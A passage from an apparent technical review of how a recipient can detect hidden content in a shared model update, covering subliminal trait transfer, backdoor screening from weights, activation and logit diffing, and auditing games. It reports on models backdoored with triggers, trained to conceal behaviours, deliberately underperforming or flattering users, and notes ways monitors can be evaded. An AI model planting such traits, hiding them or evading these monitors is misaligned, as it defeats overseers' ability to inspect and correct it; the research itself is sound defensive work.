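Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, explain why a shared starting point should be necessary. They argue that an instruction about owls slightly changes the numbers a teacher generates through accidental connections in its weights, which are unrelated to the meaning of "owl". Only a student with the same connections can link those changes back to owls. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher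 and student. If meaningful links carried the signal, the noise should have masked it. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental structure plays a part, though Hadley and Gultepe do not claim that it is the whole explanation.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models that did not share starting weights. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models for which researchers can vary the random starting weights, the training text and its order separately. They discovered that some published Pythia variants, supposedly with different starting weights, had the same ones, so they trained new models. For each pairing of teacher and student models, they fine-tuned many students on numbers the teacher generated. They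 then counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than all the control students, which had learned from ordinary numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random start, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
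| Pythia, different start and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different start and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

These results rule out the strict claim that teacher and student must share a starting point for transfer to occur. In the third row, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. But the typical gain there was under one percentage point, compared with 35 points for identical models.

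The setups differ enough to explain most of the disagreement. Cloud and colleagues averaged five runs for each pair of GPT models, and a gain of one point in a fifth of the runs would hardly show in that average. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students and looked for the unusual ones. Many of their strongest results in Pythia came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language. These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the case where the weights match. Hadley and Gultepe argue that a shared start is necessary if similar training does not produce the same accidents in separate models, but perhaps it sometimes does.

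One part of the dispute is harder to resolve. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way of making small models from large ones. With this method, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some of them from different generations of Qwen. However, the preference is much less hidden in this kind of training data, which includes the teacher's probability for "bear" even when the word never appears. In a variant with two sizes of Pythia, leaving animal names out of the comparison between the teacher's and student's probabilities stopped nearly all the transfer from the smaller model to the larger.

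### How easily the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on details of the training. Using Qwen2.5-7B, they varied the rank of the student's adapter and found that a preference for an animal usually passed best at middling ranks. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while no rank worked for dolphins. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect vanished. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model, so the title is too strong. Neither a sender nor a recipient could still assume in advance whether a trait would pass.

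The system prompt had an even larger influence. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when the same prompt was present, compared with 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. When they trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt, they recovered most of the effect by switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen".

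This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, which is somewhat reassuring. But a recipient who tests the update under one system prompt and uses it under another could miss a trait that appears only under the second. The prompt would then work much like a backdoor trigger that nobody chose.

### Related traits, and topics without the attitude

A recipient who somehow learned which trait the teacher had might still test for the wrong one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher with one trait changes a student's leaning towards every other trait in the same category. For a teacher trait z and a possible answer z′, their score is

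SL(z, z′) = mean log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

where the mean runs over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" A teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" by more than it raised "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. With 29 rivals in each case, that still leaves the teacher's trait on top far more often than luck would. But the winners were often its relatives: in 508 cases, an answer from the same group, such as a neighbouring colour or a city in the same region, beat it. All of these students shared a base model with their teacher.

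This finding seems to count against the idea that the links between traits and numbers are random. If they were, we would not expect a tiger teacher and a lion teacher to produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong found that traits which shifted the teacher's numbers in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72. The numbers seem to depend partly on what the trait means, even if nobody can see that meaning by reading them.

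A student model sometimes picks up its teacher's favoured subject without the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images. They had each teacher produce 100,000 number sequences, trained students on these alone, and then measured how the students represented 160 unrelated pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the representations had moved towards those of pictures of the teacher's favoured subject, although the training included no images and did not change the part of the model that first processes them. For animals and colours, the average movement was 5.4% of the distance between the representations of pictures of other animals or colours and those of pictures of the favoured one. With 10,000 sequences, it was only 0.8%.

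They also trained students from teachers that had instructions to hate a subject. The images moved just as far. In text, the answers depended on the subject:

| Share of answers naming the trait as a favourite | Teacher told to love it | Teacher told to hate it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 42% | 39% |
| Owl | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

A teacher that hated cats produced students that said they loved them, whereas the original model named a cat 8% of the time. These students picked up the topic almost entirely without the attitude, though for crimson the attitude clearly made a difference. The cat figures come from only three students per teacher, and one student of the cat-hating teacher also named the cat in 60% of its answers about animals it hated. Amjith and colleagues could usually identify the subject from the update's weights, even when it did not appear in generated pictures.

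### When both organisations hold the same base model

Subliminal learning is strongest between models that share a base model, as the two organisations' models do. The risk comes from how the sender made its training data, before the update was shared. No subliminal learning occurs when the recipient adds the update to its own copy of the base model.

Suppose the first hospital does not want to train on real patients' reports, so it uses a copy of the shared base model to write 10,000 invented ones. Another department fine-tuned that copy last year. Radiologists at both hospitals read the invented reports and find nothing wrong. If the earlier fine-tuning introduced a fault, the update trained on these reports could contain it too. A training proof would correctly confirm that the hospital used these reports and no others, but it would not reveal the fault.

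The second hospital might refuse the update and ask for the invented reports instead, since people can read reports but not weights. It would then control the training, using the reports to train its own copy of the base model. But the risk of transferring hidden traits would remain, because that copy starts from the same weights as the model that wrote the reports, and students with this shared starting point pick up hidden traits most readily.

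A sensible agreement would therefore require the sender to name any model that wrote part of the training data and to give its version, fine-tuning history and system prompt. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations look at where data and models come from, as well as how a model behaves. Generating the data with a model from an unrelated family should reduce the hidden transfer considerably, though the results from Pythia and OLMo suggest that it won't always eliminate it. Reports written by people avoid the problem altogether, but they can still cause emergent misalignment if enough of their advice is bad.

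Nobody yet knows how large the risk is in a real exchange. Most of these experiments involve favourite animals and colours and use datasets generated entirely by one teacher, and Cloud and colleagues describe their own prompts as simplistic. The misalignment results are the most worrying, because a filter that removed more than half of the teacher's output did not stop the trait from transferring.

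## Can the recipient read the content from the weights alone?

A recipient who cannot rely on the training data can still examine every number in the update. Several research groups have tried to use these numbers to work out what a model has learned, with little or no testing of how it answers. Some of their methods sort an update into known classes, such as "backdoored" and "harmless". To confirm that it is getting only radiology, the second hospital needs a list of everything in the update, which is harder to produce.

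### Splitting an update into directions

Most of these methods start with singular value decomposition, which FlexMoRE used to break updates into rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vₖ is an input pattern, and uₖ is the output pattern that the update adds when vₖ occurs. Both have length 1, and the singular value σₖ gives the strength of the effect. The input patterns are at right angles to each other, as are the output patterns, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

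The table shows an update to the four weights of a layer with two inputs and two outputs, along with the two pieces that add up to that update. Real entries would be far smaller.

| | Whole update | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into output 1 | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Weights into output 2 | 4, 5 | 4.5, 4.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Singular value | | 6.71 | 2.24 |

The first piece responds when both inputs rise together, and it raises output 2 three times as much as output 1. The second responds to the difference between the inputs. The squared singular values, 45 and 5, add up to 50, which is the sum of the squared entries of the update. The first piece therefore accounts for 90% of that sum.

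The decomposition does not show what these patterns mean. In a language model, each pattern is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. To interpret one, someone has to find out when it appears or which words it makes more likely.

### Monitoring the strongest directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue that the strongest directions of an update often correspond to behaviours the model has just acquired. They point out that this must happen when a layer receives the same input at every training step, because the total change to its matrix then has rank 1, however many steps the training takes. The examples that teach a backdoor all contain a trigger, so they may have a similar effect.

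Their monitor works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the results of the attention and feed-forward blocks.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations at any token. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two vectors point the same way.)
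4. When the model is in use, flag any input that takes a similarity outside its recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The method needs no example of the unwanted behaviour, and it limits false alarms. Among n ordinary conversations, the newest has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations.

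Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests.

| How the model acquired the backdoor | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Adapter, any one of three trigger words | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger word | 100% | 0.56% |
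| Full fine-tuning, two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Their summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the adapter in the second row. They attribute its low rate to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the chats used to set the normal ranges. When they trained a replacement with three unusual words, the rate rose only to 69.70%, although the monitor caught more of the attacks before the model began to answer. Common words therefore don't seem to be the whole explanation, but the replacement was somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

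What the monitor catches also depends on the quality of the sender's training data, which the recipient doesn't control. Zhong and Raghunathan first trained their fully fine-tuned models on a poorer dataset, and the monitor flagged 56% of conversations when the trigger was two words together and 73% when it was either of two words. They got the figures in the table after improving the data.

The same directions can reveal what an update was meant to remove. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The monitor flagged only 36% of questions on those subjects. But suppressing the flagged directions as the model ran raised its biology test score from 31.2 to 56.2, compared with 63.7 before the forgetting, which shows that much of the "forgotten" knowledge was still there.

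This kind of monitor catches a backdoor when someone uses it, so it helps a recipient that has already installed the update. It helps less in deciding whether to accept an update, because it cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from the sample conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that an attacker could evade the monitor by shuffling the model's internal units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction meaningless. Shuffling would change the weights enormously, so a drift bound would expose it.

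### One adapter, many files

An adapter file contains the two thin matrices B and A, not their product. If the sender doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, the file looks different but the update is the same. More generally, for any r by r matrix G that has an inverse,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so infinitely many files describe one update. A classifier trained directly on the files may learn the quirks of a particular pair of matrices instead of the properties of the update. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity before any learning starts:

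1. Apply QR factorisation to each thin matrix, which gives B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂. The columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each R is a small r by r matrix.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get the core, M = R₁R₂ᵀ.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of M.
4. Multiply its output directions by Q₁ and its input directions by Q₂. The results, with M's singular values, are the decomposition of the full update.

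With a fixed convention for the signs of the vectors, every equivalent pair of matrices now gives the same answer unless some singular values are equal. The method also takes little compute. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the core is only 16 by 16, and the program never has to write out the 16.8 million entries of the full update.

W2T (Weight-to-Token) trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict facts about the adapter from these pieces. Han and colleagues compared it with three networks that read the raw files and with GLNet, an earlier design in which the network itself handles the ambiguity. The scores below run from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

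| What the network had to predict | Best network on raw files | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial features in an image adapter's training pictures | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bird traits in an image adapter's training pictures | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Emotions in a language adapter's training text | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Removing the ambiguity turns a weak result on faces into a good one. Even W2T is not far above chance on emotions, the only one of the three tests that involves a language model. W2T was much better at predicting how well an adapter would perform, estimating scores on a set of school science questions with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. But a hospital can measure performance itself, and would rather know what the adapter had learned.

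Han and colleagues drew the test adapters for all these predictions from the same collections as the training adapters. They also tried W2T on less familiar material, using the version trained on science questions, without further training, to find adapters for the same task in a mixed pool. Its average ranking score was 65.7 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for a direct comparison of the raw weights. But for adapters trained on school maths, it scored 25.0 and the direct comparison scored 33.4.

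Large collections can also contain near-duplicates, which make a method look better than it is. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, studied adapters that each teach an image model one face. They found a direction in the weights for baldness, and moving an adapter along it gradually removed the person's hair. But the 64,974 adapters depict only 9,256 people. The researchers split their sample by adapter, not by person, so the same face could appear in both the training and test data.

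### Screening for backdoors

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also used singular values to pick out backdoored adapters. For each of four attention matrices in a single layer, they computed five numbers:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the update
- the largest singular value as a share of the sum of them all
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are nearly equal
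- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are much larger than the rest

In the two-by-two example, the share is 6.71 / (6.71 + 2.24) = 0.75. A backdoor that ties one trigger to one response should concentrate the update in a few directions, which raises the share and lowers the entropy.

A simple classifier using all twenty numbers correctly sorted all 100 test adapters, 50 harmless and 50 backdoored, for each of three base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. No single statistic worked as well, and the best one varied between models. It was kurtosis for Llama (an average score of 0.98 on the same scale as above), the share for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82).

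The test adapters closely resembled the training adapters. The researchers trained the two sets separately, but with the same two kinds of trigger, the same rank and the same proportions of poisoned examples. They also built a separate classifier for each base model and assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade it. Even for adapters like these, 50 correct detections out of 50 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

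Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) set a harder test in *Weight Oracles* by training a detector without any examples of backdoors. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" from the rows of another network's weight matrices. They trained it on about 4,400 tiny networks with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless fault. The fault most like a backdoor gave one token an outsized influence on the network but had no planted response. They then asked the model 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them backdoored, and combined the answers into a suspicion score.

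The detector scored 0.93 when tested on only the simplest kind of backdoor, and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. The table compares the detector with the best hand-made statistic on that mixture.

| Backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to look normal on known statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but 50 times weaker | 0.45 | 0.77 |
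| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The hand-made statistic measures changes in the attention block, which a trigger at the end of the input can largely bypass. It works very well on the backdoor it suits but no better than chance on two of the others. Kabra and colleagues note that Pitzalis and colleagues (2026) independently found the same weakness in statistical detectors, whose success on familiar attacks did not carry over to new ones. The perfect scores for adapters may not carry over either.

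The Weight Oracle would also raise too many false alarms for routine use. At the setting that catches 94% of the simplest backdoors, it wrongly flags 20% of clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had such a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones. It has been tested only on toy networks of about 2,000 weights, and it takes a whole network as input, not an update. Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to become impractical beyond a few million weights, and the rank-16 adapter described earlier, covering 128 matrices, has almost 17 million.

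There is a wide gap between detecting that a network is abnormal and working out what it does. Kabra and colleagues had first trained a language model to carry out a small network's calculations from its weights. It reached 99% accuracy, but only when ordinary code handled the steps between matrix multiplications. Starting the backdoor detector from this model lowered its score on the mixed test from 0.81 to 0.73. The detector recognises statistical signs of a backdoor and does not trace how the backdoor works, so a flagged network still has to be investigated by other means. (That may not always succeed, since cryptographic methods can hide a backdoor so that no efficient procedure will trigger it.)

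### Translating the weights into words

A language model's last step multiplies its internal vector by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers can apply the same matrix to vectors from earlier in the network to see which tokens score highest at that point, a technique called the logit lens. Amjith and colleagues adapted it to updates with their weight lens, which projects the change in the weights onto the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores suggest what the update promotes. The method needs the base model and the update, but no training data or specially trained interpreter.

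They tried it on the students from their subliminal learning experiments and report that it identified nearly every student's trait. The task may be easier with these students because much of the change they undergo amounts to adding the same vector to the model's activations whatever the input. When the researchers added that vector to the base model, its representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the trait by about twice as much as the student's had.

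Each of these students also had just one trait, usually one that a single word can name, unlike refusing slightly less often or leaving a particular kind of security hole in code. Even with "cat" at the top of the list, the recipient couldn't tell whether the teacher had loved cats or hated them.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a model to describe its own update in a phrase or a sentence. The recipient has to run the updated model, but only to ask it one fixed question, so there is no need to guess which inputs might reveal the hidden content.

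The researchers first make many updates whose content they know. They then train a single extra adapter, the interpreter, which they apply on top of each updated model in turn. Training minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ; Mᵢ + A)

Here Mᵢ is the model with the i-th update, A is the interpreter, qᵢ is the question, and yᵢₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. The interpreter and the question are the same for every model, so consistently getting the answer right requires using something the update changed.

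For their main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 updates, each with a different hidden topic and a trigger code. One update made the model bring up the NBA whenever a message began with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits. When asked with the code whether language models are smart, the model compared them to star basketball players. It gave an ordinary answer when the code was wrong or missing, because training had penalised any departure from the base model's behaviour in those cases.

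The researchers trained the interpreter on 4,660 of the updates and tested it on the other 100. The question was "What topic were you trained on?" Another model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (almost identical). For example, "Jazz Education" scored 3 when the correct answer was "Jazz Documentaries". On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the interpreter averaged 4.76. Asking the updated model the same question without the interpreter scored 1.21. Guessing the topic from the updated model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

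The interpreter still worked after some changes to the updates. It scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position in the message, although all the triggers in its training were numerical codes. It also worked on adapters of higher rank. On fully fine-tuned models, it did well with Gemma and less well with Qwen.

A change in the kind of content defeated it. Goel and colleagues trained a second interpreter on updates that had each learned about one invented news event from 100 stories, and asked it for the headline. Each interpreter did well on its own kind of update and failed on the other:

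| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Interpreter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the updated model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues blame the small size and narrow range of their training sets. They think more varied sets might help, but nobody has yet shown this. For now, a recipient would have to make thousands of updates on its own base model for each kind of content it was worried about, and it would have no interpreter for kinds it had not thought of.

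The method also failed to find triggers. The researchers retrained the interpreter to report the first three digits of the trigger code instead of the topic. It got none of 100 right on any of five models, as expected from guessing. They compare the task to finding a password from a program that stores only its hash. Anyone who reads the program can see what it will do when given the right password, but the password is much harder to recover. They describe this explanation as partly speculative. A recipient that had learned the hidden topic could still reject the update without knowing the trigger.

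### Why labels do not add up to a list

Each of these test updates contained one thing to find, and the researchers knew what kind of thing it was. The second hospital's update would mix vocabulary, writing habits, facts and perhaps changes in refusals. Singular value decomposition gives a complete list in the sense that its pieces add up exactly to the update. A rank-16 adapter on 128 matrices has 2,048 of these pieces, and it is hard to say what each one represents.

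Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on the published chat versions of three language models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the ones with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then described, in at most ten words, what ten conversations from each end had in common. Some descriptions were informative. For instance, all three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which apparently nobody had documented.

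Other descriptions lost information. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations at one end were about Chinese political ideology, and the rest covered programming, Japanese and the First World War. The short description mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. In a post about the work, *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan call the method coarse-grained and say it cannot handle superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Singular vectors are always at right angles, so they cannot match overlapping features one for one.

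OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could compare the descriptions with what the model was trained on. Midjourney prompts appeared in the descriptions of three directions although they made up only about 0.1% of the data, while political content, which made up between 1.7% and 3.7%, appeared in none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data does not change how a model behaves. OLMo also trained on a fair amount of maths, for example, but answers only 8.5% of questions correctly on a standard test of school maths problems. Their explanation may well be right, but a recipient without the data could not tell whether a missing subject had left no trace in the model or the method had failed to detect it.

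They recommend testing the model's behaviour to confirm what the descriptions suggest. Emoji appeared in the descriptions of 26 directions in Qwen, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

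## Can the recipient find the content by running the updated model?

The recipient holds both the base model and the update, so it can run the base and updated models side by side. Ordinary testing shows how often the updated model fails on the kinds of prompt the recipient thinks to try. Comparing the two models' activations or output scores can also point to subjects nobody thought to test, although this has worked best on updates much simpler than the one a hospital would send.

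### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the second hospital gives the updated model 3,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the model fails on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. To lower it to one in a million, the hospital would need about three million prompts.

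The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. Testing 3,000 rewordings of 50 questions gives much less assurance than testing 3,000 separate questions. Rare inputs are a bigger problem. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one request in a million, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of containing it. The 0.1% limit would still be correct for ordinary requests, but someone who knew the trigger could put it in every request.

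Language models' outputs are also partly random, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore gives each prompt its own failure probability. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will nearly always pass a single try, but has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. Running every prompt 100 times is impractical, so the paper proposes using a quick first round to predict which of the prompts that passed are worth retrying.

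The hospital also needs to test the exact version it will use, whether it merges an adapter into the base model or keeps it separate. Merging rounds the combined weights to the base model's precision, which can erase small changes, so the two forms can behave differently even though they should be equivalent in theory. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared the two forms of 51 trained models on 3,406 prompts. The two forms gave the same answer between 92.4% and 99.1% of the time. Only three models met the paper's preset standard of at least 99% agreement and almost unchanged overall results.

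### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Testers have to guess which prompts will reveal a problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that for some updates they don't have to. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, looks for signs of the training subject while the model reads text about other things:

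1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the activations halfway through the network for the first five tokens of each passage.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into words. One way is the logit lens described earlier. Another, Patchscope, inserts the average into a short prompt and records which token the model predicts next.
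4. Add a scaled-up copy of the average to the model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts. This is called steering, and it exaggerates whatever the update added.

One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, after training on number sequences. Patchscope's top tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began to describe coffee for cat lovers.

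Minder and colleagues measured how useful these clues are by giving them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six had been trained to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was the model with a preference for cats. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject.

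| What the agent had | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues present this success mainly as a warning. They think such models are unrealistically easy to read because every training example concerns the same subject. A model can then reduce its loss by favouring that subject whatever the input. When they replaced this constant bias with the base model's activations, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their own training data. Two of the three models also got better at predicting ordinary text.

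Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, though for two of the three the drop was small. General training in conversation left little or no trace, and adapting models to a realistic specialist field left traces of intermediate strength.

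An honest sender has good reason to mix its data, as Morrison and colleagues did to preserve their maths expert's other skills. The better the first hospital trains its model, the less this method is likely to find. The method is also best at detecting what all the training examples have in common. Here that would be radiology, which the second hospital already knows about. If one report in a hundred contained a patient's name, the names would probably contribute very little to the average.

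### Comparing output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token, instead of activations. For a token v that might follow a text x, they compute

D(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

Suppose the text is "The train was late, so we" and fine-tuning has greatly raised the score for "cake". Both the original and fine-tuned models may still be almost certain not to write "cake" next. One such rise could be an accident, so Kocher and colleagues look for tokens whose scores rise in many contexts. They typically use the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how many lists they appear on.

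This approach works better than the Activation Difference Lens when the training data is mixed. On models that had learned false facts about baking cakes, it found more relevant tokens at every ratio of ordinary text to cake documents tested, up to 2:1. An agent given these tokens also did better. All the models compared were versions of one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, trained on one subject, so the size of the advantage may differ for other models and subjects.

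Kocher and colleagues also tried a much harder case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had planted 52 beliefs in it and trained it to hide them. The beliefs were about supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin".

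The choice of text affected the results. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only with text in other languages, and a belief about writing probabilities as odds showed up with school maths problems. The second hospital would therefore want to run the comparison on several kinds of text, including medical reports.

The researchers had the list of beliefs, which made it much easier to match tokens to them. Someone without the list would see "Kotlin" and know to ask the model about Kotlin, but could not tell that the belief was about reward models disliking a particular feature of the language. Some tokens would also mislead them. In many of the models trained partly on ordinary web text, pornographic words rose in the rankings. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the base model had learned to suppress such words and that the extra training partly undid this.

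A ranking of tokens mixes together everything the update changed. To separate the subjects, they put the score differences into a large table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token. They keep only the largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to the original:

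M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears in each context. Because no entry in either matrix can be negative, groups can only add to each other, which usually makes them easier to interpret than singular vectors.

The researchers applied this to a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in computer code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained mostly coding words, with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments of words in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. This is close to the list of contents a recipient would want. However, the user has to choose the number of groups, and nobody has shown that the method can separate the dozens of subjects in a realistic update.

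### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants something in a model and another tries to find it. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective in the original version of the model with 52 beliefs. In another game, human auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. They classified only one correctly.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that demonstrated it or invented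 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

The investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
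| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words the helper model supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The two best tools make the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, while the third keeps it in that role but sets how its answer begins. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, because the agent had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked there. The agent then compared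 how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

A recipient could use the same trick to look for a condition that it would never have thought of. However, success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder method of concealment. On models trained on conversations with the stronger method, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. (The conversation models had also trained on equal numbers of ordinary conversations, which may have diluted the traces.)

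Tools that examine the model's internals raised the agent's success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger concealment training. None of these tools compared the model with its base model, as the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining do, so AuditBench does not show how much a recipient would gain from having both models.

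Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. They give three reasons:

- The agent often neglected the tool. When it could have the model continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs.
- Noisy results distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.
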